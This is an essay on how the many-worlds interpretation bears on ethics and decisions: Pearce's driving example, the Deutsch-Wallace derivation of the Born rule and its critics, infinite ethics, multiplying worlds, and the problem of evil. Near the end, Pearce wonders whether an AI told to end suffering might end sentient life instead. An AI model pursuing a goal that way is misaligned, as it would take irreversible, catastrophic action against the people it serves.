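The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with Pearce in 2008, the year the essay appeared, and held in *Living in Many Worlds* that the many-worlds interpretation leaves practical decisions largely unaffected. The physicist Sean Carroll defends the same view at more length in his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*, in a passage that Lit Hub published online as *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*.

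Carroll begins with self-interest. In his example, a philanthropist offers you a million dollars if an electron's spin turns out to be up and asks you for one dollar if it is down, with equal weights. You should accept, just as you would in a single world. But if you have already seen "down", the million going to another version of you gives you no reason to hand over a dollar, because after the branching you are two people.

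Carroll thinks rule-based ethical theories carry over unchanged, because they judge acts rather than their results. But many such rules treat knowingly harming someone as much worse than exposing someone to a small risk, and an Everettian driver knows that the drive will hurt somebody. Taken literally, a ban on knowingly causing injury would forbid every drive and most other acts.

Utilitarians face a different puzzle. If each measurement of an electron's spin doubled the number of worlds, and the world contained more happiness than suffering, switching on a machine that only measured spins would be the best deed in history, although nobody would notice any difference. Carroll proposes multiplying the well-being in each branch by the branch's weight before adding. The total then stays the same, and utilitarians should act as they would in a single world with random outcomes. He points out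 that energy is conserved across branches only if one weights it in the same way.

The comparison with energy makes the proposal natural but doesn't prove it, since quantum mechanics has a formula for the energy of a superposition and none for its well-being. Kent's simulated universes also showed that a number attached to a branch need not measure how much is at stake there.

Carroll allows one exception. Suppose an experiment has two equally weighted outcomes, one extremely good for everybody and one slightly good for everybody. People who care only about equality would approve of it in a single world, where everyone shares the same result. If there are many worlds, they might object, because the people in one branch do far better than those in the other. Carroll doubts that inequality between people in different worlds should matter much.

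Many worlds might change how people feel about outcomes even if it doesn't change their choices. The LessWrong post *ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* accepts the usual decision theory but suggests that someone who has been in a car crash can take comfort in the branches where it did not happen. By the same reasoning, a driver who gets home safely has reason to be sorry about the branches where they crashed.

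### Why weight might matter

A pedestrian hit in a low-weight branch feels as much pain as she would in any other. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so reducing a branch's amplitude reduces everything in it by the same factor without changing what happens there, including in her nerves. Nobody can feel the weight of their own branch. The weight of ours must already be tiny after billions of years of branching, yet pain has not grown fainter. If weight matters morally, it cannot be because it measures how intense an experience is.

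The physicist David Deutsch proposed another basis for it, in the theory of rational choice. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, asked what a quantum bet is worth to a rational player who has no concept of probability. In a simple case, a measurement has two outcomes of equal amplitude, which pay £0 and £10, and money is a fair measure of what the player wants. If this bet is worth *V*, then taking the other side, which pays £0 or loses £10, is worth −*V*. Adding a guaranteed £10 to that side makes it pay £10 or £0 and raises its value to £10 − *V*. This is the original bet with the outcomes exchanged, so £10 − *V* = *V*, and *V* is £5. The player therefore acts as if each outcome had a probability of one half. Deutsch extends the result to unequal amplitudes by dividing the outcomes into equal parts.

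Classical decision theory shows only that rational people act on some set of probabilities. They could give a fair-looking coin a 99% chance of heads without breaking the theory's rules. In Deutsch's argument, by contrast, the physical state of the system fixes the probabilities, as *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) explains.

Wallace (2009) turned the argument into a formal proof in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. The proof relies mainly on three of the axioms Wallace defends there. Under branching indifference, branching in itself is neither good nor bad, so a rational agent doesn't care whether a measurement happens if it divides the future without changing what anyone gets. Diachronic consistency requires the agent's preferences now to agree with those of the agent's future selves. Under state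 supervenience, two acts are equally good if they leave the world in the same physical state.

In the drive example, the injury has a weight of 0.000001 and safe arrival has the rest. Suppose everyone who arrives safely makes a measurement that divides their part of the wave function into 999,999 branches of equal weight. By the first two axioms, this makes the drive neither better nor worse. There are now a million branches of equal weight, with an injury in one. If the people in each branch erased all records except whether an injury had occurred, the physical state would be the same whichever branch had the injury. By the third axiom, it therefore makes no difference which branch has the injury, so the agent has to treat it as one case in a million.

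Counting branches fails this test. Suppose an agent receives a reward worth *r* if a spin is up. With one branch for each result, the bet is worth *r*/2. If those who see "up" then make a second, pointless measurement, two branches out of three contain the reward and the bet's value rises to 2*r*/3, although nobody has gained anything. Wallace adds that nobody could act on a preference about the number of branches, because branching is constant and uncontrollable.

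Critics accept the mathematics but dispute the axioms. Kent denies that the axioms define rationality and argues that some coherent strategies violate them. Mandolesi (2018) checks the proof in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* and concludes that it does not show that Everettians would be rational to decide by the Born rule. He also reports a worry that the proof is circular. Physicists say that branches have separated once the interference between them is negligible, but calling a small amplitude negligible may already assume that weight works like probability.

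### Price on victims in low-weight branches

The Australian philosopher Huw Price (2008) objected in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that the whole approach mistakes a choice about many people for a gamble by one. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to grow a mirror copy of his left leg and attach it, and he accepts despite some risk. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body, take the good leg from the copy, and leave a legless twin in another ward. When the twin wakes up and complains, he will be shown the consent form. Price is much less happy with this plan, and learning that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight does not reassure him.

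He explains that in a single world we can ignore the patient whom the operation might cripple, because the low probability makes us confident that no such patient will exist. On Everett's view the patient does exist. In 2004, Hilary Greaves had proposed in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* that weight could replace probability and serve as a "caring measure", a measure of how much an agent should care about each branch. Price replies that she has not explained why anyone should care less about a person who certainly exists.

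Price also does not accept that a rational agent must add up welfare across branches. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes nobody worse off, yet many people would think it worse because it is unfair. Price thinks an Everettian may care in the same way about how welfare is spread across branches, and might refuse to let a descendant in any branch fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains to the others. He argues that rationality concerns how people pursue what they care about, and that under Everett's theory they have something new to care about.

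Wallace answers that his theory can already accommodate most of this. Agents moved by Price's examples can assign a greater disvalue to bad outcomes and still weight them by the Born rule. Wallace does not feel inclined to do so himself ("Call me callous"). His proof excludes only agents who would refuse to accept a disaster of any weight, however small, in return for an ordinary benefit. They violate an axiom of continuity, under which a small enough change in an act never reverses a preference. Wallace defends the axiom by arguing that no physical agent can make infinitely fine distinctions. Kent calls the excluded kind of strategy "Price-Rawlsian", after Price and John Rawls, the philosopher who judged societies by how their worst-off members fare.

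Price argues persuasively that logic alone doesn't force us to follow weight, but he offers less help with what to do instead, as he admits. The leg operation also differs from driving because the copy exists only to supply the leg, while the pedestrian also benefits from living in a society where people can drive to hospitals. If she would accept a one-in-a-million risk for that benefit, the driver can appeal to what she would have chosen beforehand. The version of her who gets hit may reasonably find this little comfort, but so may the victim of an accident in a single world.

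### Who has a reason to drive differently

People who already minimise expected suffering, and accept weight as the measure of how much a branch counts, have no reason to change their driving, but those who ignore very small probabilities may have one. Price suggests that degrees of belief have a limit of resolution, below which we act as if the unlikely victim did not exist. An Everettian cannot honestly do that, so someone who has been rounding one in a million down to zero must either start counting it or find another reason not to. Counting it gives the half unit in the first example, which would justify a short delay even in a single world, since a million such drives would injure about one person.

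One can still ignore futures whose weight falls below some cut-off. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) recommends ignoring futures such as one in which a smartphone turns into a replica of a salamander. It accepts, however, that many worlds may raise moral problems, and mentions a patient offered a treatment with several quantum outcomes. A cut-off is harder to accept when it excludes road accidents, because their weights are far larger and the victims are people.

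The other group cares especially about the worst-off branch. In its pure form, this concern cannot guide a driver, because the worst branch contains a catastrophe whether one drives fast, drives slowly or stays at home. A milder version gives extra weight to people who do much worse than their counterparts elsewhere. If it multiplies their suffering by ten, slowing down prevents five units instead of half a unit, and the driver should accept a delay ten times as bad. This change is in the direction Pearce wanted, and many worlds are the reason for it if the driver objects to the inequality between branches and not just to the injury.

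With the patient in the car, however, the multiplier applies to both victims. The totals become 10 at normal speed and 105 at the lower speed, so the driver should still hurry.

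## Whether anything we do changes the total, 2018 to 2026

A driver who slows down to reduce expected suffering assumes that suffering across all worlds has a meaningful total, and that slowing down can change it. Neither assumption is certain. The total may be infinite, or the number of worlds may grow so fast that the present hardly affects it. Reality may also contain the same things whatever anyone does.

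### Infinite suffering

Pearce raised the first of these worries himself. In the essay on BLTC's site, he imagines someone who concludes that suffering must be infinite and that reducing it "would still leave an infinite amount behind". This could lead to "a hopeless fatalism". Pearce calls this premature because he doubts that the idea of a physically real infinity is meaningful. He writes that the infinities in the equations of physics have always turned out to be "vicious" and to give meaningless results.

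That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The infinities physicists had to remove were infinite values for measurable quantities, such as the energy of an electron's own field. An endless space with a finite amount of matter in each region doesn't produce such values, and cosmologists routinely use models of that kind.

In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) examined what utilitarianism would imply in an infinite world. Suppose that infinitely many people have lives above some fixed positive value, and infinitely many have lives below some fixed negative value. Adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change an infinite quantity, so people who judge acts by the total value of the cosmos must be indifferent between ending a famine and causing one. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis". Switching to average well-being does not help, because nobody can change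 the average of infinitely many lives.

Bostrom thinks that the world is probably infinite, but the paralysis requires much less than that. Vinding points out, in his post *Suffering, Infinity, and Universe Anti-Natalism*, that even a convinced finitist cannot reasonably give infinity a probability of zero. Someone who is 99% sure that all the suffering in reality comes to 10³⁰ units, and otherwise thinks it infinite, expects

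0.99 × 10³⁰ + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞

Pearce's doubts make an infinite world less likely, but they don't restore a finite sum.

One way to handle this is to compare worlds place by place. In one of Bostrom's examples, an immortal person gets 2 units of well-being every day in the first world, and 1 unit every day in the second, except for a single day with 3. Both totals are infinite. But over any set of *n* days, the person gets 2*n* units in the first world and at most *n* + 2 in the second, so the first world has more well-being over any three or more days. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule that therefore ranks the first world higher. By the same rule, curing one toothache improves an infinite universe if everything else stays the same.

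Comparing two worlds is harder when each is better than the other in infinitely many places. Suppose well-being repeats the pattern 3, 2 in the first world and 4, 0 in the second. If the numbers belong to successive days, the first world has the higher total in each consecutive pair, 5 to 4. If they belong to people, who have no natural order, one can equally well group three people from the odd places with one from the even places, and then the second world has the higher total in each group, 12 to 11. This problem arises only for someone whose acts affect infinitely many lives.

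Vinding prefers to count only the difference that an act makes. He imagines an Earth with an infinite past full of holocausts and one hundred years left. Its inhabitants would be right to prevent the next holocaust despite that past. Distant galaxies are as far beyond our influence as the past is beyond theirs, so it is hard to see why those galaxies should stop anyone from acting.

An act might still have infinite effects, and by Vinding's own reasoning nobody can rule that out, even for the choice between strong and weak coffee. He proposes ignoring sufficiently small credences, since people cannot distinguish credences that differ only at the nineteenth decimal place. He would also limit the influence of expected value on moral decisions, for instance by giving it 40% of the seats in an imagined "moral parliament". Pearce objected to people rounding small risks down to zero, which Vinding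 recommends here. But accident statistics support a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, whereas there is no evidence that weak coffee is infinitely worse than strong.

Having infinitely many branches does not by itself make total suffering infinite if the suffering in each branch is multiplied by the branch's weight. For example, if the branches have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each contains 100 units of suffering, the weighted total is 100 units. The total becomes infinite if space is infinite within the branches, but infinite space would cause the same problem in a single world.

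Vinding also argues that even strict negative utilitarians, whose view seems to imply that the end of all life would be good, could have reason to preserve civilisation. (Pearce told Sosis that he would, "fancifully", press an OFF button, but he rejects any attempt to end all life and wants to reform genomes instead.) If a civilisation could one day create new universes, or slow the rate at which nature produces them, it might affect an infinite amount of suffering, and strict negative utilitarians would have reason to preserve it if its influence reduced that suffering. Vinding admits that the influence could equally make things worse, and he recommends not creating universes at all. Until somebody knows which way the effect would go, the argument supports research more than it supports preserving civilisation.

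He thinks making universes is a more likely route to infinite effects than a civilisation that lasts forever, because some risk of extinction every year seems to make extinction practically certain eventually. That is true if the risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, but it may not be if the risk keeps falling. If the risk is 1/4 in the first century, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving forever is one half.

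### Worlds that multiply

Fin Moorhouse's 2020 post *Ethics in Many Worlds* considers what follows if branching keeps creating more people. In its main example, every world splits into ten each day. Moorhouse can book a five-hour spa visit today or a two-hour visit in ten days, at the same price, and will spend the other day at work. Neither visit leaves lasting benefits or fond memories. Today's visit looks like the obvious choice. But by the tenth day there will be 10¹⁰ copies of Moorhouse, who would together enjoy 2 × 10¹⁰, or 20 billion, hours at the spa, against 5 hours today. (The post first says that each world splits into two, and then calculates with ten. With two, the later visit would still win by 2,048 hours to 5.)

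Harms grow in the same way. A half-hour dental procedure in ten days would cause 5 billion hours of discomfort, so it would be better to have the one-hour procedure today, and this would be true even if today's procedure took all day. Anyone who reasoned like this about the abolitionist project would sacrifice nearly everyone alive now for the slightest improvement later. Real branching is also far faster than in Moorhouse's example. *The Many Worries of Many Worlds* (Qureshi-Hurst, 2023) quotes Carroll's estimate that about 5,000 atoms decay in a human body every second. If each decay splits the world in two, one world becomes 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ worlds in a second, a number with more than 1,500 digits.

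Moorhouse adds that the stakes are so much higher if worlds multiply that even someone who thinks it very unlikely should act as if they do. In the spa example, let *p* be the probability that copies count, and suppose that otherwise one measures by weight, which makes the visits worth 5 hours and 2. The later visit has the higher expected value if

*p* × (20 billion − 5) > (1 − *p*) × 3

which is true if *p* is above about 1.5 in ten billion. But this calculation assumes that one person today is worth the same on both views. One could just as well assume that the 10 billion copies on the tenth day are together worth as much as the one person on the other view. The later visit then gains almost 2 hours if copies count and loses 3 if weights do, so *p* has to exceed 0.6. Neither view supplies the exchange rate, so the high stakes are partly a product of where one starts counting.

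In his 2018 post on many worlds, Vinding answered the growth argument before Moorhouse made it. He quotes Tegmark, who denies that the number of universes rises over time. Tegmark counts the distinguishable regions the size of the observable universe at a given instant and gets a fixed number, 10 to the power of 10¹¹⁸, for temperatures below 100 million kelvins. An observer passes from one such state to another that includes an extra instant of memory. Vinding compares the worlds to the strands of a rope, which lie together and later separate, so that "no new worlds are really added".

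Vinding supports this picture with speculative proposals that the quantum multiverse and the one produced by inflation are the same, but the picture does not depend on them. *Eternalism and Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes a version of Everett's theory in which worlds are always separate and diverge without splitting. If the worlds were separate from the start, then 10 billion people with identical experiences enjoy the spa today, and the earlier visit comes out ahead by the same ratio as it does by weight.

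| What one adds up | Five hours today | Two hours in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that exist at the time | 5 | 20 billion |
| Lives that will later diverge | 50 billion | 20 billion |
| Weight | 5 | 2 |

Moorhouse doubts that so many minds could share one body. Suppose engineers build a conscious machine and then slice every wire lengthwise to make two working machines. It would be odd to say that the original had contained two minds all along, and odder still if they repeated the slicing ten times. The objection is fair, but it does not show that branching doubles what matters. After the slicing, both machines are in the same branch and each has its full weight, whereas a quantum measurement divides the weight between its results.

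Wallace's *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that splitting and diverging may be two descriptions of the same reality, with no fact about which is correct. Wallace also strengthens his earlier view that nobody can count branches. He now argues that there is not even an approximate number, and that a finer description need not preserve the ratios between branch numbers. Moorhouse had argued that vague boundaries do not matter, since we count people even though their boundaries are vague too. But the later spa visit is the better choice only if there are more than 2.5 copies on the tenth day for each one today, and Wallace gives reason to doubt that any such ratio exists.

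Some physicists would like to restore the counting of worlds. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) develops a theory of discrete worlds, many of which can occupy the same branch. At a measurement, the fraction of worlds that moves into each branch equals the branch's weight. Since existing worlds only move, counting them favours the spa visit today. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) proposes instead that outcomes with greater weight later produce proportionally more branches. This would also match the Born rule in any experiment, but the total number of branches would keep growing, and Moorhouse's argument would apply in full. A counting rule can therefore match every measurement without settling whether tomorrow matters more than today.

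### A total that stays the same

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argued in a 2021 blog post that quantum multiverse theories "undercut half of ethics". He wrote that total reality is the same whatever we do, so no act relieves any suffering or adds any joy, and preventing an evil only changes which branch one inhabits. He saw the same problem in the philosopher David Lewis's view that every possible world is real.

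Suppose a woman finds an injured stranger who will suffer an extra 1,000 units if she does not call an ambulance. If she lets a quantum coin decide, she fails to call in branches with half the total weight, so the weighted suffering is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. If she instead thinks about it and decides to call, as people like her nearly always do, stray quantum events in her brain might still stop her in branches with a total weight of 0.001, which leaves 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Her decision reduces the weighted suffering from 500 to 1, although a list of what happens somewhere would be the same in both cases, with some branches containing the call and others not. She does not move to a better branch, since nobody can move between branches.

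Pruss could reply that the weights were already settled, because the Schrödinger equation is deterministic and the early state of the universe fixed the 0.001. That is true, but the total of suffering is also settled in advance in a single world with deterministic laws. Most philosophers think that choices can still matter in such a world, because the future depends on them. If she had chosen differently, the stranger would have suffered more. Pruss disagrees, and in the comments he describes himself as an incompatibilist, someone who thinks that free will and determinism cannot both exist. This is a respectable position, but it gives him no objection to Everett that wouldn't apply equally to any other deterministic theory.

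His argument does pose a problem for those who reject weights as a measure of moral importance. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which concerns the evidence for many worlds, stresses that a history containing life is actual even if its weight is tiny. If all that matters is whether a victim exists, the woman cannot prevent the stranger's suffering by calling. Price, who asked why anyone should care less about a person who certainly exists, needs an answer to Pruss. Price could appeal to fairness across branches, but under any such principle the woman's call can improve things only if the branches' weights matter somehow.

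A reader of Pruss's post offered another reply. Two strangers are drowning, and two rescuers can save one each. If either rescuer holds back, the other will act, so one person survives whatever you do. The reader asked what the point is of you being the one to act. Some people would answer that the stranger in front of you needs help and the total doesn't matter. The reader was not sure the case applies to quantum branches.

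Pruss thinks duties of this personal kind are at risk too. If I continue into every branch, I will behave well in some and badly in others whatever I decide. If branching replaces me with new people, I neither comfort nor insult the sufferer I am talking to, although my successors will do both. He sees more room for such duties if infinitely many minds share each body and each mind follows one path, but few Everettians believe this. The first problem is less serious than it looks, because even in a single world a kind person has some chance of behaving badly. On the second, Qureshi-Hurst cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that strict identity is not what matters. Parfit thought dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, I can care about what my successors do in the way I care about what I will do tomorrow.

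### Horrors and consolations

Even if our choices make a difference, they cannot affect most of the multiverse, and some philosophers ask how we should regard the parts we cannot change. Qureshi-Hurst approaches this through the problem of evil, the difficulty of reconciling suffering with a loving and all-powerful God. She uses the theologian Marilyn McCord Adams's idea of horrendous evils, which give a person reason to doubt whether their life could be good for them on the whole. If Everett is right, some version of each of us lives through such evils wherever physics allows it.

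She thinks this enlarges the old problem, because many more people suffer, and adds a new one. In a single world governed by chance, God might create people and hope they escape the worst, but a God who chose Everett's laws would have made horrors certain. She denies that the happy branches compensate for this, because it is wrong to cause one person intense pain so that another can feel an equal pleasure.

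The enlarged problem depends on counting people. Qureshi-Hurst assumes for the sake of argument that splitting is fundamental, and says little about how branches are weighted. If they are weighted, horrors make up a share of reality equal to their probability in a single world. Her new problem remains even then, because it requires only that the victims exist. It would also arise in an ordinary universe large enough to contain every possible life.

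In a series of posts since 2024, Jonah Wilberg has looked for the ethical importance of many worlds in feelings and character instead of decisions. He writes in *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil* that the theory can ease regret about a choice between two good lives, because in some worlds one took the other path. Qureshi-Hurst tried something similar before an interview for her dream job. She told herself, partly in jest, that she would get it in at least one world, but she found that another version's success would not really comfort her. After all, if there were only one world and she missed out, somebody else would still get the job. She can consistently be appalled by the suffering of other versions, because pain can matter whoever feels it, whereas Wilberg's consolation seems to require that the lucky person is in some sense oneself.

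Wilberg grants that comfort of this kind does not address what he calls cosmic unfairness, the fact that anyone has to suffer such things. William Hunt, in the book *Evil and Many Worlds*, argues that since we cannot know whether good outweighs evil across the multiverse, we should suppose that they balance, and that free will then shifts the balance towards good. Wilberg finds the second step implausible. The first is no better, because not knowing which is greater gives us no reason to think that they are exactly equal.

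Wilberg also considers Yudkowsky's advice to make the future fairer where we can and to treat everything out of reach as if it were past. He observes that we would succeed in some branches and fail in others. He ends with Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker*, whose narrator sees creatures suffer more than he can accept, yet worships the creation that contains them. Wilberg takes this as a model for feeling both horror at the injustice of the multiverse and admiration for its order. He does not claim that the beauty justifies the pain. A reader can fail to feel the admiration without reasoning badly, and neither attitude implies what anyone should do.

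### Pearce since 2022

Pearce has not found this kind of peace. In the 2022 interview, he said that Everett's idea still "profoundly disturbs" him and described reality as "fundamentally evil". When Sosis asked about the greatest challenges to his project, he set aside his fear of an Everettian multiverse and discussed only the part of spacetime that we can affect. He thought the main obstacle there was that people still have children by ordinary sexual reproduction. In May 2025, he returned to the subject of life beyond Earth in a London talk called "AI and Cosmic Rescue Missions".

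In comments collected on his website, Pearce (2026) admits that contemplating the multiverse makes him prone to fatalism and to what psychiatrists call "learned helplessness". He therefore wants to hand as much of the work as possible to "abolitionist AI", AI that works to end suffering and would not share these "frailties of spirit". He wonders whether it could finish the project this century, when he had expected it to take several. Handing the work to AI would help if fatalism is only a mood that stops people from working, but not if fatalism is correct, because a machine that reasoned well would reach the same conclusion. Pearce also asks whether AI told to end suffering might end sentient life instead of redesigning it.

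The same page includes a prompt, given to a dozen chatbots, that restates his project for many worlds. In this version, suffering is never abolished, and people can only reduce its "branch-weighted measure". This goal is close to what Vinding recommended in 2018, and it avoids the problem with counting branches in the essay's rule for drivers. Pearce complains that it "doesn't resonate as strongly" as a call to end suffering. He also concedes that his prediction of a precise date for the last unpleasant experience "oversimplifies". If Everett is right, the date differs from branch to branch, and some branches have no such date.

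Pearce now speculates that reality contains no information, much as a library of every possible book would contain none. He suggests that if we understood this, we would see why "nothing could be any different from how it is". He hopes he is wrong, and says he would be if experiments found even the slightest departure from the Schrödinger equation. Wallace thinks experiments may well rule out or confirm theories with such departures within the next few decades.
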